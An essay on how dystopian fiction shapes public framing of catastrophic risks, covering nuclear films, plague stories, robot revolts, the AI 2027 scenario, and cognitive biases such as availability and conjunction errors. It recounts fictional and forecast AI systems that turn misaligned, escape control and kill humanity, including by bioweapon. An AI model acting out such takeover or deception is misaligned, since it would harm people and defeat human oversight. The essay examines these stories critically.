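# How dystopian science fiction shapes the framing of catastrophic risks from AI, nuclear war, bioweapons and climate change

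## Background: catastrophic risks, the stories told about them, and how a story frames a risk

Dystopian science fiction depicts futures that have gone badly wrong through war, disease, environmental ruin or machines that people can no longer control. Far more people have seen a film about the end of civilisation than have read a technical study of how it might happen, so films and novels supply much of the imagery with which the public, and many experts, picture nuclear war, engineered disease, climate change and artificial intelligence (AI). Scholars, campaigners and AI researchers disagree about how this imagery affects people's judgement of the dangers.

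### Existential and catastrophic risks

An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) sorts these risks into four classes: extinction, permanent stagnation, a future that is advanced but irreparably flawed, and a future that begins well but is later ruined. A risk can qualify even if nobody dies. For example, a stable world regime that blocked further progress forever would count as permanent stagnation.

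Bostrom explains why the line matters with a thought experiment from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of humanity, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Most people see the largest difference between peace and the first war, but Parfit saw it between the two wars, because the surviving 1% could still carry on human history. Bostrom roughly estimates that if a billion people could live on Earth for another billion years, extinction would prevent at least 10^16 lives of normal length. He openly assumes that possible future people count as much as living ones, which other philosophers dispute.

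A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on a global scale, whether or not humanity could recover. Existential risks are a subset of these. Writers set very different thresholds for how much harm counts. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) gives several million deaths, or severe disruption of the global order, as examples of sufficient harm. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) requires about a tenth of the world's population to be affected, and limits the term to disasters from which recovery is possible. In US homeland security law (govinfo, *Title 6—Domestic Security*), a 2022 definition of existential risk covers only extinction.

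These differences matter for fiction because most disaster plots need survivors. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) criticises public debate for grouping together mass death, the fall of states, extinction and permanent loss of human control, although civilisation can collapse without the species dying out. In *The Terminator* (1984), machines have killed most of humanity, but the survivors are winning the war. If they rebuilt afterwards, the film would show a catastrophe, but not an existential one.

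Nuclear war is considered a catastrophic risk because enough soot from burning cities could reach the upper atmosphere to dim the sun and damage harvests for years, even in countries that took no part in the fighting. The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) stresses that every step in this process adds uncertainty, from the number of warheads fired to how modern cities burn and how high the smoke rises.

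Engineered disease counts as a catastrophic risk because a laboratory could produce an organism to which people have no defence. *It is now 85 seconds to midnight* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2026), the yearly statement that sets the Doomsday Clock, mentions pathogens designed with the help of AI and "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of natural ones. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) adds that several AI developers released models with extra safeguards in 2025 because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

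The Bulletin lists climate change because carbon dioxide has reached 150% of its preindustrial level, and heat, floods and drought already kill and displace people on several continents. It is less clear whether the danger is existential. Roger Pielke Jr., writing for AEI, a Washington think tank, interprets the US government's 2024 assessment of global catastrophic risk to mean that the consequences are local and regional.

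The concern about AI is partly that people will use it to build weapons or mount attacks, and partly what Bengio and colleagues call loss of control, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control with no clear way to regain it. Nothing of the kind has yet happened on a catastrophic scale, so the case for concern rests on theory, laboratory experiments and trends in AI capabilities.

### A short history of the stories

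The runaway-machine story, in which a machine escapes human control and turns on people, is older than the computer. Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* (1818) follows the same pattern without a machine. A scientist makes a living creature, cannot control it and comes to ruin. The Czech playwright Karel Čapek set a similar story in a factory in *R.U.R.* (1920), the play that introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. His robots, artificial workers made of flesh rather than metal, revolt and kill every human except one, whom they spare so that he can rediscover the formula for making more of them.

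In Literary Hub's *It's Been 100 Years and the Robots Still Haven't Taken Over*, the literary scholar Roslynn Haynes treats *R.U.R.* as the prototype for later robot stories, from Fritz Lang's film *Metropolis* (1927) to *The Terminator* and *The Matrix* (1999), and finds that with few exceptions fictional robots are a threat. SF Encyclopedia's *Robots*, a longer survey, gives a more mixed history, in which the American magazines of the late 1930s were full of noble, lovable and self-sacrificing machines. Isaac Asimov said he invented his Three Laws of Robotics, a built-in code of ethics for robots, in reaction to a prevailing "Frankenstein complex", but the encyclopedia finds little sign of one in the stories of the time.

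The mood of robot stories changed after the atom bomb. In Jack Williamson's "With Folded Hands ..." (1947), robots ordered to guard people from harm obey so literally that they tranquillise or lobotomise anyone who is unhappy. Most robot stories of the 1950s centred on some kind of conflict. The mood in print then lightened again, and the killer machine returned most strongly on screen, in films such as Stanley Kubrick's *2001: A Space Odyssey* (1968), where the ship's computer HAL 9000 kills all but one of the crew, and *The Terminator* (1984). Haynes's generalisation therefore fits film better than print, though film is what most people know.

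Nuclear war inspired a larger body of work. In Nevil Shute's novel *On the Beach* (1957, filmed in 1959), the last people alive wait in Australia for the fallout to reach them. A deranged general starts a nuclear war in *Dr. Strangelove* (1964), and an electronic fault starts one in *Fail Safe* (1964). The BBC commissioned *The War Game* (1966) but then withdrew it from distribution as too realistic. The American television film *The Day After* came out in 1983 and the British *Threads* in 1984. In *Introduction*, the opening essay of a Bulletin issue on doomsday films, Drollette (2026) says that *Threads* may be the first feature-length film to show the effects of a nuclear winter. In Kathryn Bigelow's *A House of Dynamite* (2025), a single missile of unknown origin heads for the United States.

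In plague stories, blame for the outbreak shifted over time from nature to science and its misuse, at least in the best-known titles. An airborne illness empties the world in *Earth Abides* (1949), and a satellite brings a microbe down from space in *The Andromeda Strain* (1969). In Stephen King's *The Stand* (1978), a virus escapes from a research laboratory by accident. A terrorist releases one in *12 Monkeys* (1995), and in *28 Days Later* (2002) the virus again comes from a laboratory.

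Fiction took up climate collapse late and has produced fewer classics about it. *Soylent Green* (1973) is set on a hot, overcrowded and hungry Earth, and *Waterworld* (1995) on one flooded by melting ice. *The Day After Tomorrow* (2004) compresses climate change into extreme storms and a sudden ice age. Scientific American's *Death to Humans! Visions of the Apocalypse in Movies and Literature* (2010), a list of staff favourites from before the present AI boom, has twelve entries under war and three under machine takeover. The list is not a representative sample, but it is a reminder that for decades the standard fictional apocalypse was nuclear.

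### How a story frames a risk

A frame is a selection of causes, culprits, victims and remedies from which an audience infers what kind of problem it faces. News reports and speeches have frames too, but a plot can hardly do without one, because the writer must decide who or what starts the disaster, how fast it moves, whom the audience follows and what, if anything, might stop it. Each decision excludes alternatives, and the audience seldom notices because nobody in the film argues for the choice.

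In *The Terminator*, for example, a computer network called Skynet, built for American defence, starts a nuclear war and then hunts the survivors. Facing defeat in 2029, it sends a killing machine back to 1984 to murder Sarah Connor, a waitress whose unborn son will lead the human resistance. The resistance sends a soldier back to protect her.

| Element | Choice in *The Terminator* | A choice another writer might have made |
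|---|---|---|
| Cause | A defence computer acquires a mind of its own and judges all people a threat | Haste, poor testing or commercial pressure among the people who built it |
| Culprit | The machine | The company that sold it, or the officials who gave it control of weapons |
| Pace | One decision in a fraction of a second, then immediate war | Years of growing dependence, with many chances to turn back |
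| Victim | All humanity, in the person of one young woman | The groups that faulty or abusive systems would harm first |
| Remedy | Courage and physical force | Safety tests, laws, treaties, or a refusal to connect the system to weapons |

None of the entries in the middle column follows from the idea of a dangerous machine alone. The sequel, *Terminator 2: Judgment Day* (1991), has the same machine and the same war in the background, but its heroes set out to find the engineer whose research will lead to Skynet and to destroy the work in his company's laboratory. This shifts much of the responsibility to a firm, and the remedy becomes stopping a line of research. *On the Beach* offers no remedy, because the war is over when the book begins and the characters can only choose how to face their deaths.

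### How a story might stay with its audience

One way a film's framing could affect how viewers judge real risks is through the availability heuristic, the habit of judging an event likely when examples of it come easily to mind. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described it in 1973. In one of their experiments, most people thought that K was more common as the first letter of English words than as the third. The reverse is true, but it is easier to think of words by their first letter. The heuristic usually works well because common things tend to be easy to recall, but it misleads when something else, such as a memorable film, makes examples come to mind easily.

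Narrative persuasion is a change of belief or attitude caused by absorption in a story, without explicit argument. Someone who is caught up in the plot and cares what happens to the characters has less attention left for objections, and may adopt the story's assumptions without weighing them. Availability does not require this absorption, only a memorable image, which can come from a poster or a joke.

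Either process may change what people think about without changing what they want done. Salience is how much an issue is on people's minds, and attitude is what they think of it and its possible remedies. After a film about nuclear war, one viewer may want disarmament and another a missile shield. The issue has become more salient for both, but a poll on arms policy might show no net change. Studies that measure worry and studies that measure support for a policy can therefore get different results for the same film without contradicting each other.

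*Envisioning AI futures* (Vicsek and Pinter, 2026) distinguishes what people can imagine from what they expect. Vicsek and Pinter interviewed 60 students in Budapest, none in technical subjects, in two waves between 2021 and 2025. The students first described the worst and best futures with AI they could imagine, however unlikely, and in another part of the interview said what they thought would happen. For the bad future, many thought first of *The Terminator*, and about a third used film titles as shorthand; one answered, "Like the Matrix!" Their descriptions of good futures were brief and abstract. The students did not usually take the films as forecasts, but they thought milder versions of the same problems might be real.

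Only 15 of the 60 students said they liked science fiction, so its images evidently reach people who do not seek them out. The interviews show that the students drew ready-made scenes from fiction, which is a weaker influence than belief, though possibly a more widespread one. The sample is small, young and educated, and the interviews cannot show what the students would have believed if the films had never existed.

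### Why fiction weighs more where precedents are few

In the spring of 2023, as prominent technologists called for a pause in AI development, the cryptographer Matthew Green remarked that the AI safety community seemed to be split between people worried about biased content and "people who saw Terminator too many times", and asked whether the debate could go no further than that. The political scientist Daniel Drezner responded in *Why Science Fiction Informs How People Think About Science Facts*. He argued that people make sense of a new problem through the examples that come to mind most easily, a tendency known as the availability heuristic. There are few historical examples to draw on for the end of the world, and fewer still when the threat is a new technology rather than an old danger such as plague. People therefore turn to fiction about as readily as to fact, especially since, on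 Drezner's reading of the research, they do not process the two in fundamentally different ways. The trope they borrow then frames the conversation. Experts do this too. Drezner cites the investor Ian Hogarth, who drew on *Jurassic Park* in a newspaper essay warning about advanced AI.

The premise is broadly sound. Bostrom makes the same observation in risk analysis, noting that humanity has no record of surviving the threats it is now creating. If Drezner is right, fiction should also shape views of some of the four risks more than others. Pandemics have a long history, warming has a temperature record, and nuclear weapons have Hiroshima and Nagasaki, though no two nuclear powers have ever fired nuclear weapons at each other. AI has the thinnest record, so films should have the most influence there. This remains a prediction, because Drezner offers telling examples but no measurements. Drezner's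 argument also implies that fiction's influence should weaken as people gain experience of real AI. Vicsek and Pinter, whose second round of interviews followed the arrival of chatbots, suggest that such experience may be starting to compete with the films.

People disagree about whether borrowing from fiction is helpful or harmful. Some see the stories as useful warnings that make a remote danger concrete enough to act on. Others think the stories give people a wrong picture of the danger, so they watch for the wrong signs and want the wrong remedies. A third view, close to Green's jibe, is that talk of AI catastrophe is itself science fiction in technical language. The disagreement depends on five questions that evidence can at least partly answer. How far do the stories differ from technical analysis of the same risks? Do they change public opinion? Do they influence what governments do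 and where money goes? Does the resemblance to fiction damage the credibility of people who work on these risks? And do stories about rogue AI affect the behaviour of AI systems trained on them?

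## The view that apocalyptic stories are useful warnings

People who value apocalyptic stories as warnings argue that a society must be able to picture a disaster before it can weigh it. In *Nuclear fear and anxiety*, Wertsch (2025) points out that the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed only on a small scale what an all-out nuclear war would do. Wertsch, who studies collective memory, draws on research that treats imagining the future as closely related to remembering the past. People use the stock plots of their culture to do both.

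Many cultures have an old story in which a community saves itself by destroying its enemy. That story is dangerous when both sides have nuclear weapons, because each side then depends on the other's restraint for its own survival. Wertsch argues that people therefore need new stories, and he sorts films and television series in which nuclear war happens by how they end. Some end in ruin followed by renewal, as in *The Day After*, where a healthy baby is born among the dying. A few end in extinction, as *On the Beach* does. Others, such as the television series *Fallout* (2024), end in a permanent collapse of civilisation.

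Wertsch also observes that people in public debate seldom distinguish between these endings and instead express a general fear of nuclear war, which can extend to nuclear power stations. This counts against the argument, because films may leave people with more dread than understanding. That may be enough for campaigners, who need some anxiety to mobilise anyone.

The German-Jewish philosopher Günther Anders made a deeper version of the argument. In a 1956 passage that Dawsey (2026) quotes, he wrote that people can make hydrogen bombs but cannot adequately imagine what the bombs would do, or mourn the hundreds of thousands they can kill. Anders called this mismatch the Promethean gap. In "Commandments in the Atomic Age", which the website Aphelis excerpts, he adds that the people who control the weapons are no better at closing the gap than anyone else. He concluded that fear is a duty. The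 Brooklyn Rail's *Welcome to the Anderscene* (2024) quotes his instruction to "have the courage to be afraid", and to force oneself to feel as much fear as the danger warrants.

If Günther Anders is right, people begin with far too little fear, and a vivid story moves them towards the correct amount. That would answer the common complaint that frightening films distort otherwise sound judgement. The argument depends on how much fear people start with, which probably differs between risks and between decades. Günther Anders was also writing about a moral effort, which is quite different from watching a film. The novelist Charlie Jane Anders extends the argument to popular culture. In *Pop culture is no longer full of apocalyptic nuclear visions*, she argues that books, films and television were vital in helping people visualise nuclear war, and that the decline of such stories has made it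 easier to deny a danger that has returned.

### The self-preventing prophecy

Costello (2014) gave a dissertation on Günther Anders the title *Publishing Words to Prevent Them from Becoming True*. The American physicist and novelist David Brin has a shorter name for the same ambition. A self-preventing prophecy is a warning that makes its own scenario less likely, because people hear it and act. Brin, in *The Self-Preventing Prophecy*, an essay of 1999, takes George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four* as the leading case, and adds *Dr. Strangelove*, *On the Beach* and *Fail Safe* for accidental nuclear war and *Soylent Green* for environmental ruin. Taken together, his essays imply a causal chain with five links:

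1. **Depiction.** A writer shows a particular failure vividly and credibly.
2. **Attention.** Large numbers of people start to take that failure seriously.
3. **Mobilisation.** Some of them work against it, as campaigners, voters or officials.
4. **Correction.** Their criticism forces those in power to see the mistake and change course.
5. **Avoidance.** A disaster that would otherwise have happened does not happen.

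The fourth link rests on Brin's view that rulers have always ruined their countries through self-deception, and that only others' criticism reliably catches such errors. He thinks science, courts, democracy and markets work because they expose mistakes that the people in charge would rather hide. A warning should therefore do the most good where its audience is free to complain, and little elsewhere.

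Brin is more careful about cause and effect than his examples suggest. In *George Orwell and the Self-Preventing Prophecy*, he says it is undeniable that these works drew attention to the failures they depict, but that whether they made a difference "can never be proved". He also remarks that nobody compiles lists of narrow escapes. This is a fair point, because avoided disasters leave few records compared with the archives and memorials left by real ones, so historians could easily underrate a warning that worked. The same lack of records makes it easy to credit a famous novel with an effect it did not have. Charlie Jane Anders makes a more modest claim for the nuclear films, which she says built support for safer policies in combination with decades of activism.

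### Stories as recruiters

Some activists say that apocalyptic stories moved them to act. Helen Caldicott, an Australian physician and one of the best-known campaigners against nuclear weapons, credits books and films, including *On the Beach*, with inspiring her. According to Drollette, who introduces her 2026 essay on the subject, the stories and the news coverage of nuclear testing made her determined to respond through the same media rather than hide. In 1982 the Canadian filmmaker Terre Nash recorded one of her speeches for the documentary *If You Love This Planet*. The US Department of Justice labelled the film foreign propaganda, which made it famous, and it went on to win an Oscar.

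A historian writing for the American Historical Association describes a slower effect from *On the Beach*. He saw the film with friends on New Year's Eve 1959 and came out around midnight to crowds celebrating in Times Square. The contrast stayed with him, and when in the early 1980s he began studying how nuclear weapons had influenced American culture, films became a central part of his research.

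Such testimony is good evidence that a story can matter to a person, but poor evidence of how often that happens. Both accounts are recollections from decades later, and people who saw the same films and did nothing have no reason to write essays about it. But the argument from recruitment does not require a large average effect. A film that left a million viewers unmoved but helped to produce one campaigner like Caldicott might still have mattered a good deal, even though a survey of its audience would find no effect.

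### Plans that fail on screen

A story can also test an official plan by following the people who would have to carry it out. A plan can state that officials will direct relief from a protected headquarters, but a film has to show them trying. In *Threads*, city officials are stuck in their bunker while the city falls apart. Drezner (2026), in *The brutal, powerful legacy of Threads*, sees this subplot as an attack on what sociologists call "fantasy documents", disaster plans with no connection to what the worst case would be like. The story then continues years beyond where such plans usually stop, showing government, language and the development of children decaying across generations.

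*Threads* does not prove that British civil defence was useless, because a scriptwriter can make any plan fail. But it can raise specific questions for planners, such as who gives orders when the headquarters is buried and the telephones are dead. If they have no answer, the film has revealed a real fault. That does not guarantee that people will take notice. Drezner judges that *Threads* had less influence on opinion and policy at the time than *The Day After*, though he considers it the more devastating film.

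### Fiction as a working tool

Some organisations now commission such stories for their own use. In 2016 NATO's Allied Command Transformation, which prepares the alliance for future wars, published *Visions of Warfare 2036*, an anthology of short stories by futurist authors. According to *Imagining future biothreats*, by Lentzos, Gouyon and Balmer, NATO hired SciFutures, a company that also writes science fiction for firms such as Visa and Ford. NATO gave the writers a profile of the future from its own planning work but did not require them to be realistic. The aim was to provoke discussion about future operations, so even if none of the stories comes true, they succeed if a planner considers a possibility that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

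Lentzos and colleagues explain why imagination plays such a large part in their own field, biological weapons. There have been very few deliberate outbreaks, no state admits to an offensive programme, and American intelligence was badly wrong about the Soviet Union, Iraq, Libya and Cuba. With so little evidence, analysts may draw on fiction without noticing. Lentzos and colleagues suspect that this influence is significant, but they present it as a subject for research rather than a finding. Commissioning stories openly would at least let other analysts challenge them.

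*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is more ambitious, because its story is also a forecast. It describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, whose AI systems take over first the company's programming and then its research. China steals a copy of the AI. The systems become misaligned, meaning they pursue aims their developers did not intend, and an employee leaks the warning signs to the press. A committee of officials and executives then votes on whether to slow down. In one ending they decide not to, and by 2030 the AI systems have killed almost everyone with a biological weapon. In the other, the company switches to a safer design, and its AI turns out to be aligned.

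The team wrote the story one period at a time, starting with the period up to mid-2025. When they reached the end, they threw the draft away and started again. They drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and on comments from more than 100 people, and the blogger Scott Alexander rewrote the text to make it more engaging. AI Futures Project's *About Us* describes the exercise as a four-hour game for 8 to 14 players, who have included AI company researchers, congressional staff and journalists. The game opens in April 2027, when an American company has just built a superhuman programmer, because the team regards that as the last point in the story that is close to a robust prediction.

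One of the writers, Eli Lifland, discussed the method in an interview for the AI safety podcast AXRP (AXRP's *50* (2026)). Every added detail makes a scenario less likely. Yet a writer who always picks the most probable next event gets a future that is too calm, since something with a 3% chance each month will probably happen within a few years. The team therefore committed to specifics, including a guess about the machines' goals that Lifland recalls thinking was perhaps 10% or 20% likely. They also learned from the writing itself. They tried for some time to write a good ending in which making AI safe took longer than a few months' pause, but could not make the international politics believable.

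One drawback of the story form is that it is harder to correct than a spreadsheet. Lifland says that moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have required a lot of rewriting, so the separate timing forecasts mainly explained the team's reasoning and changed the story only a little.

The forecasts have changed since the scenario was published. At the time, the team considered 2027 the single most likely year for AI to reach general human-level ability, though their median estimates were later. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the scenario's pace, a figure they later raised to about 75%. A much larger revision came in November 2026, after the research organisation METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress at about twice its historical rate, mostly because of AI's own contribution. Lifland, Halstead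 and colleagues (2026) estimated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this put the acceleration due to AI five months ahead of the scenario. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given such a speed-up less than a 4% chance by that date.

All the update's authors now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, meaning automated researchers that a company would choose over the world's best human team working without AI. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, previously gave it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will outdo top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. They call for the industry to pause or substantially slow its most advanced work.

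### Telling a successful warning from a false one

When a predicted disaster does not come, the warning may have succeeded or it may have been groundless. Scientific American's *Are predictions of endless war self-fulfilling?* uses Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* stories to illustrate this problem. In them, the mathematician Hari Seldon foresees the fall of a galactic empire. He keeps his forecast secret because influential people who heard it might prevent the fall, and the forecast comes true. The article's title raises the opposite worry, that people who expect war may help cause it.

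Critics add that fear may produce fatalism, the belief that nothing can be done. Brin partly agrees, complaining in *Our Favorite Cliché* that most thrillers keep the hero in danger by following the rule "Society never works", under which the police are corrupt and the public are fools. Audiences who absorb that lesson have less reason to demand correction from institutions, which would break the chain at its fourth link. In *sci fi warnings and optimism calling*, Brin (2016) welcomes warnings as a start to solving problems but rejects mere gloom.

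The distinction is sensible but hard to apply in advance. *On the Beach* offers no remedy, yet it is the film that Caldicott names.

Evidence can still separate some successful warnings from false ones. For a warning to count as successful, evidence other than the story, such as records of near-accidents, must show that the danger was real. Someone must also have changed the particular thing the story warned about, after the story appeared and partly because of it. Memos and minutes can show this, and claims that a film influenced a president depend on such records. The timing counts against *Soylent Green*, which came out in 1973. New crop varieties had begun to raise harvests steeply in parts of Asia in the 1960s, so the main defence against the food shortages it depicted was already under way.

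Comparison helps where it is possible, but it can mislead. Countries where people could read *Nineteen Eighty-Four* stayed freer than countries that banned it, but the governments that banned it were already repressive, so the difference is weak evidence that the book protected freedom.

The best evidence comes from predictions recorded beforehand. In *Accountability for Everyday Prophets*, Brin proposes a public registry to show who predicts accurately. A useful entry would include what the forecaster expects to happen if nobody acts and what signs should appear along the way. The November forecast comes close, since it assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. If companies do deliberately slow down and no superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the forecast remains untested. If none arrives even without a slowdown, the predicted date was wrong, but the danger may still be real.

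## The view that stories teach the wrong picture of the danger

A registry of predictions would catch forecasters who misjudge the scenarios they choose, but it would not help with scenarios that nobody thought to enter. Critics of disaster fiction believe it causes both kinds of mistake, making some dangers seem more likely than they are and leading people to overlook others. In *The Logical Fallacy of Generalization from Fictional Evidence* (2007), Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer who has warned about advanced AI since the early 2000s, complains that when he raises the subject, the first reply mentions *The Terminator*, *The Matrix* or Asimov's robots more than half the time. He thinks these replies do harm even though the people making them do not believe the films.

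### Films as false precedents

Generalising from fictional evidence means treating events in a story as evidence of what is likely to happen. In Yudkowsky's example, people are discussing building a very smart AI, and someone asks whether that led to nuclear war in *The Terminator*. The speaker knows the film is fiction, but the question is phrased as if the war had really happened on another planet, so the listener may wonder whether it will happen again.

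Real precedents are informative because they happened. A screenwriter chose the events of Skynet's war in *The Terminator* to suit the plot, so ten such films are hardly better evidence than one. Yudkowsky illustrates the mistake by comparing zebras with the Borg, the cold half-machine people of *Star Trek*. Someone who has seen three zebras can reasonably expect the fourth to be similar. Viewers who have seen three Borg make the same inference about anyone with a computer linked to the brain, even though the Borg are fictional.

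Yudkowsky caught himself treating fiction as evidence too. Someone had cited a character in Vernor Vinge's novel *Marooned in Realtime* as a sign that brain implants would not add much intelligence. Yudkowsky objected that the character had lost most of his hardware, then realised he was arguing about a fictional character as if he were a real case. He allows that the way Vinge wrote the character might be weak evidence of what Vinge expected.

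In *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, Yudkowsky (2008) attributes the error to a mixture of availability and anchoring. Anchoring is the tendency to start from whatever figure is at hand and adjust too little. In the standard experiment, psychologists spun a wheel that stopped at 15 or 65, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median answers were 25 and 45, respectively. Even absurd anchors have this effect. People who first considered whether Einstein came to the United States in 1215 shifted their guesses about his arrival date as much as people who started from a sensible year. If films work in the same way, knowing that a plot is ridiculous does little to protect viewers from its influence.

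People also tend to deny that an anchor influenced them. This may have happened in Vicsek and Pinter's Budapest interviews. Eight of the 60 students said science fiction had not influenced them, yet seven of those eight brought it up without prompting.

But students can mention a film without overrating the chance of its plot, and only two of them considered the films highly realistic. The anchoring experiments also give people a number and ask for a number, whereas a film gives them a plot, so Yudkowsky is guessing when he infers the effect of a two-hour film from that of a brief anchor. His 2007 essay relies partly on priming, the idea that a glimpse of a word can change later judgements. Several well-known priming results have since failed when other laboratories repeated the experiments, though anchoring has held up much better.

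### Why detail makes a plot convincing

A storyteller has to be specific. Yudkowsky shows why with a parody of a thriller whose author reports uncertainty honestly. The hero boards an alien spacecraft with a weapon that is a titanium sword with 30% probability, a crowbar with 20% and a black discus with 45%. Readers would not put up with this for long, so a real author picks one weapon and keeps making such choices throughout the story.

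Each plot detail makes the whole story less probable. *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1983) states the rule that the probability of two things both being true cannot exceed the probability of either one alone. Suppose a film about accidental nuclear war has six steps, and each is 80% likely if the earlier ones have happened. The whole sequence is then only about 26% likely, even though these invented figures are far too high.

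| Step in the plot | Chance that the story has come true so far |
|---|---|
| Two nuclear powers quarrel over an island | 80% |
| A warning system reports missiles that do not exist | 64% |
| Officers pass on the alarm as genuine | 51% |
| The president cannot reach the other leader | 41% |
| The president orders a strike | 33% |
| The other side strikes back with everything it has | 26% |

The final figure is 0.8 to the sixth power. A viewer who finds every scene believable may find the whole film about as believable, although its plot is nearly three times as likely to fail as to come true. The extra steps seem to make the story more believable because they supply reasons. A president's order to launch a nuclear strike is hard to believe unless the story gives a reason for it, such as missiles appearing on a screen.

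Professional forecasters make this mistake as well. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group at a forecasting congress how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. A second group estimated the chance of a Russian invasion of Poland followed by the same suspension, and gave a significantly higher figure. The mistake can also cost money. In a study Yudkowsky cites, business students about to travel to Bangkok offered an average of $7.44 for terrorism insurance covering the whole trip and $17.19 for insurance covering only the flight home.

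A writer for The New Atlantis (2009), reporting on a talk by Yudkowsky, objected that plausible does not mean probable. People may find a detailed account easier to believe when they hear it, without holding any view about its probability. This is a fair complaint about some of the questionnaires, but it does not explain a betting experiment that Tversky and Kahneman ran with 125 students. The students could win $25 if a sequence they chose came up in rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red, green, red, red, red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the front, so it could never come up unless the shorter one did. About 65% chose the longer sequence, apparently because the extra green made it look more typical of a mostly green die.

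Far fewer people make the error of ranking the detailed description above the simple one when they are asked how many of 100 similar people fit each. Someone judging the plot in the table might therefore do better to ask how many of 100 such crises would include all six steps.

### One plot and many routes

The overall risk of nuclear war can be high even if the probability of one plot is low. The 26% in the table is the chance of nuclear war by that exact sequence. War could also start without a false alarm, for instance from a battle between conventional forces or an unauthorised launch.

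Yudkowsky points out that people tend to overestimate the chance that seven events, each 90% likely, will all happen, and to underestimate the chance that at least one of seven events, each 10% likely, will happen. If the events are independent, the first chance is about 48% and the second about 52%. If a catastrophe could happen in seven such 10% ways, and an expert proves that one of them, the plot of a famous film, is impossible, the other six still give a 47% chance of disaster. The proof lowers the risk by five percentage points, but an audience that knew only the film's plot might think the danger had gone.

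Real routes to disaster are rarely independent. One reckless government might make several of them more likely at once, which would bring the total below 52%. Treating one route as the whole danger would still be a mistake.

Reassuring stories are open to the same criticism as frightening ones. Yudkowsky imagines someone arguing that we need not worry about nanotechnology war because a UN commission will develop the technology first, prevent its spread until a defence exists that can stop every attack, and keep this up indefinitely. The argument works only if all of these conditions hold. If safety depends on five independent conditions, each 90% likely, the chance that all five hold is 59%.

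Vivid plots can also lead to narrow defences. The security expert Bruce Schneier complained that the US government was guarding particular targets against "movie-plot scenarios" of terrorism while neglecting emergency services that could have responded to any disaster. That general capacity to respond is harder to dramatise than an attack on a particular target.

### What a plot needs and a disaster does not

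The routes that people overlook probably follow a pattern. In *Existential Risks* (2002), Bostrom named the tendency to overrate scenarios that make good plots and neglect dull ones "good-story bias". He asked when anyone had last seen a film in which humanity suddenly dies out, without warning and without being replaced by another civilisation. This may be much more probable than human heroes defeating robot warriors, but it would not be very entertaining to watch.

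A popular disaster plot usually has several features that a real disaster can do without:

- A villain gives the audience someone to blame. Many people doing ordinary things can cause a disaster between them, as farmers might by relying on the same few crops.
- A visible start, such as a launch or an escape from a laboratory, tells everyone that the emergency has begun. A slow decline may have no such moment, and people may argue for decades about whether it is happening.
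- Speed keeps the story within two hours.
- A fair fight keeps the outcome in doubt. Yudkowsky complains that *The Matrix* brings to mind robot armies that win after a long struggle, when a machine far more intelligent than people might win at once.
- Survivors let the story continue, and give the audience someone to care about.

Some well-known stories don't fit this list. *On the Beach* has no villain on screen, no fight and no survivors. The list describes a tendency in popular films, and even some of those are exceptions.

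Bostrom suggested that people who suspect themselves of good-story bias should lower their estimates for dramatic scenarios and raise them for dull ones. He thought this might raise their estimate of the total risk, since they may have dismissed the dull scenarios as too far-fetched. His criticism of films is therefore compatible with the view that the public worries too little. However, he offered the bias as a hypothesis and called the evidence on how people misjudge risks ambiguous.

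Researchers can also focus on single, decisive catastrophes. *Governing Boring Apocalypses* (Liu, Lauta and Maas, 2018) argues that studies of existential risk have concentrated on "one-hit-KO" events, such as a global nuclear war, that might finish humanity directly. The paper uses a formula from disaster studies in which risk is the product of hazard, vulnerability and exposure. In an earthquake, the hazard is the shaking ground, the vulnerability is the weakness of the buildings, and the exposure is their location in an earthquake zone. Most disaster films are about the hazard, but because the three terms multiply, halving the vulnerability reduces the risk just as much as halving the hazard.

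The vulnerabilities that Liu and colleagues list would be hard to film. They include power grids with no protection against solar storms, computer chips with the same security flaw in machines all over the world, and populations that distrust the authorities during an epidemic. A society with enough of these weaknesses could go into a long decline after a fairly small shock, which they call a boring apocalypse. They also count the public habit of stereotyping and dismissing disaster scenarios, which they call "Terminator headlines", as a vulnerability. If they are right, a stock story can slightly increase the danger it depicts. They make an exception for the most extreme hazards, such as a physics experiment that left this region of space uninhabitable, because a well-run society would fare no better against them than a fragile one.

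Liu and colleagues offer a classification but do not estimate how likely any boring apocalypse is. They also draw on studies of past civilisations, whose collapse ended states and cultures but not the human species. This evidence supports their case better for catastrophic risks than for existential ones.

The American critic Susan Sontag worried more about how disaster films felt to watch than about which disasters they chose. *The Imagination of Disaster* (Sontag, 1965) discusses the monster and invasion films that followed Hiroshima and Nagasaki, mostly from the 1950s. She found a stock plot in which a threat arrives, few people believe the hero at first, cities fall, scientists and generals confer, and a last weapon saves the world. She thought these films expressed a real dread of the bomb but turned it into an enjoyable spectacle, which left people apathetic about the danger. On that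 account, a film about destruction may relieve people of the fear that Günther Anders considered a duty.

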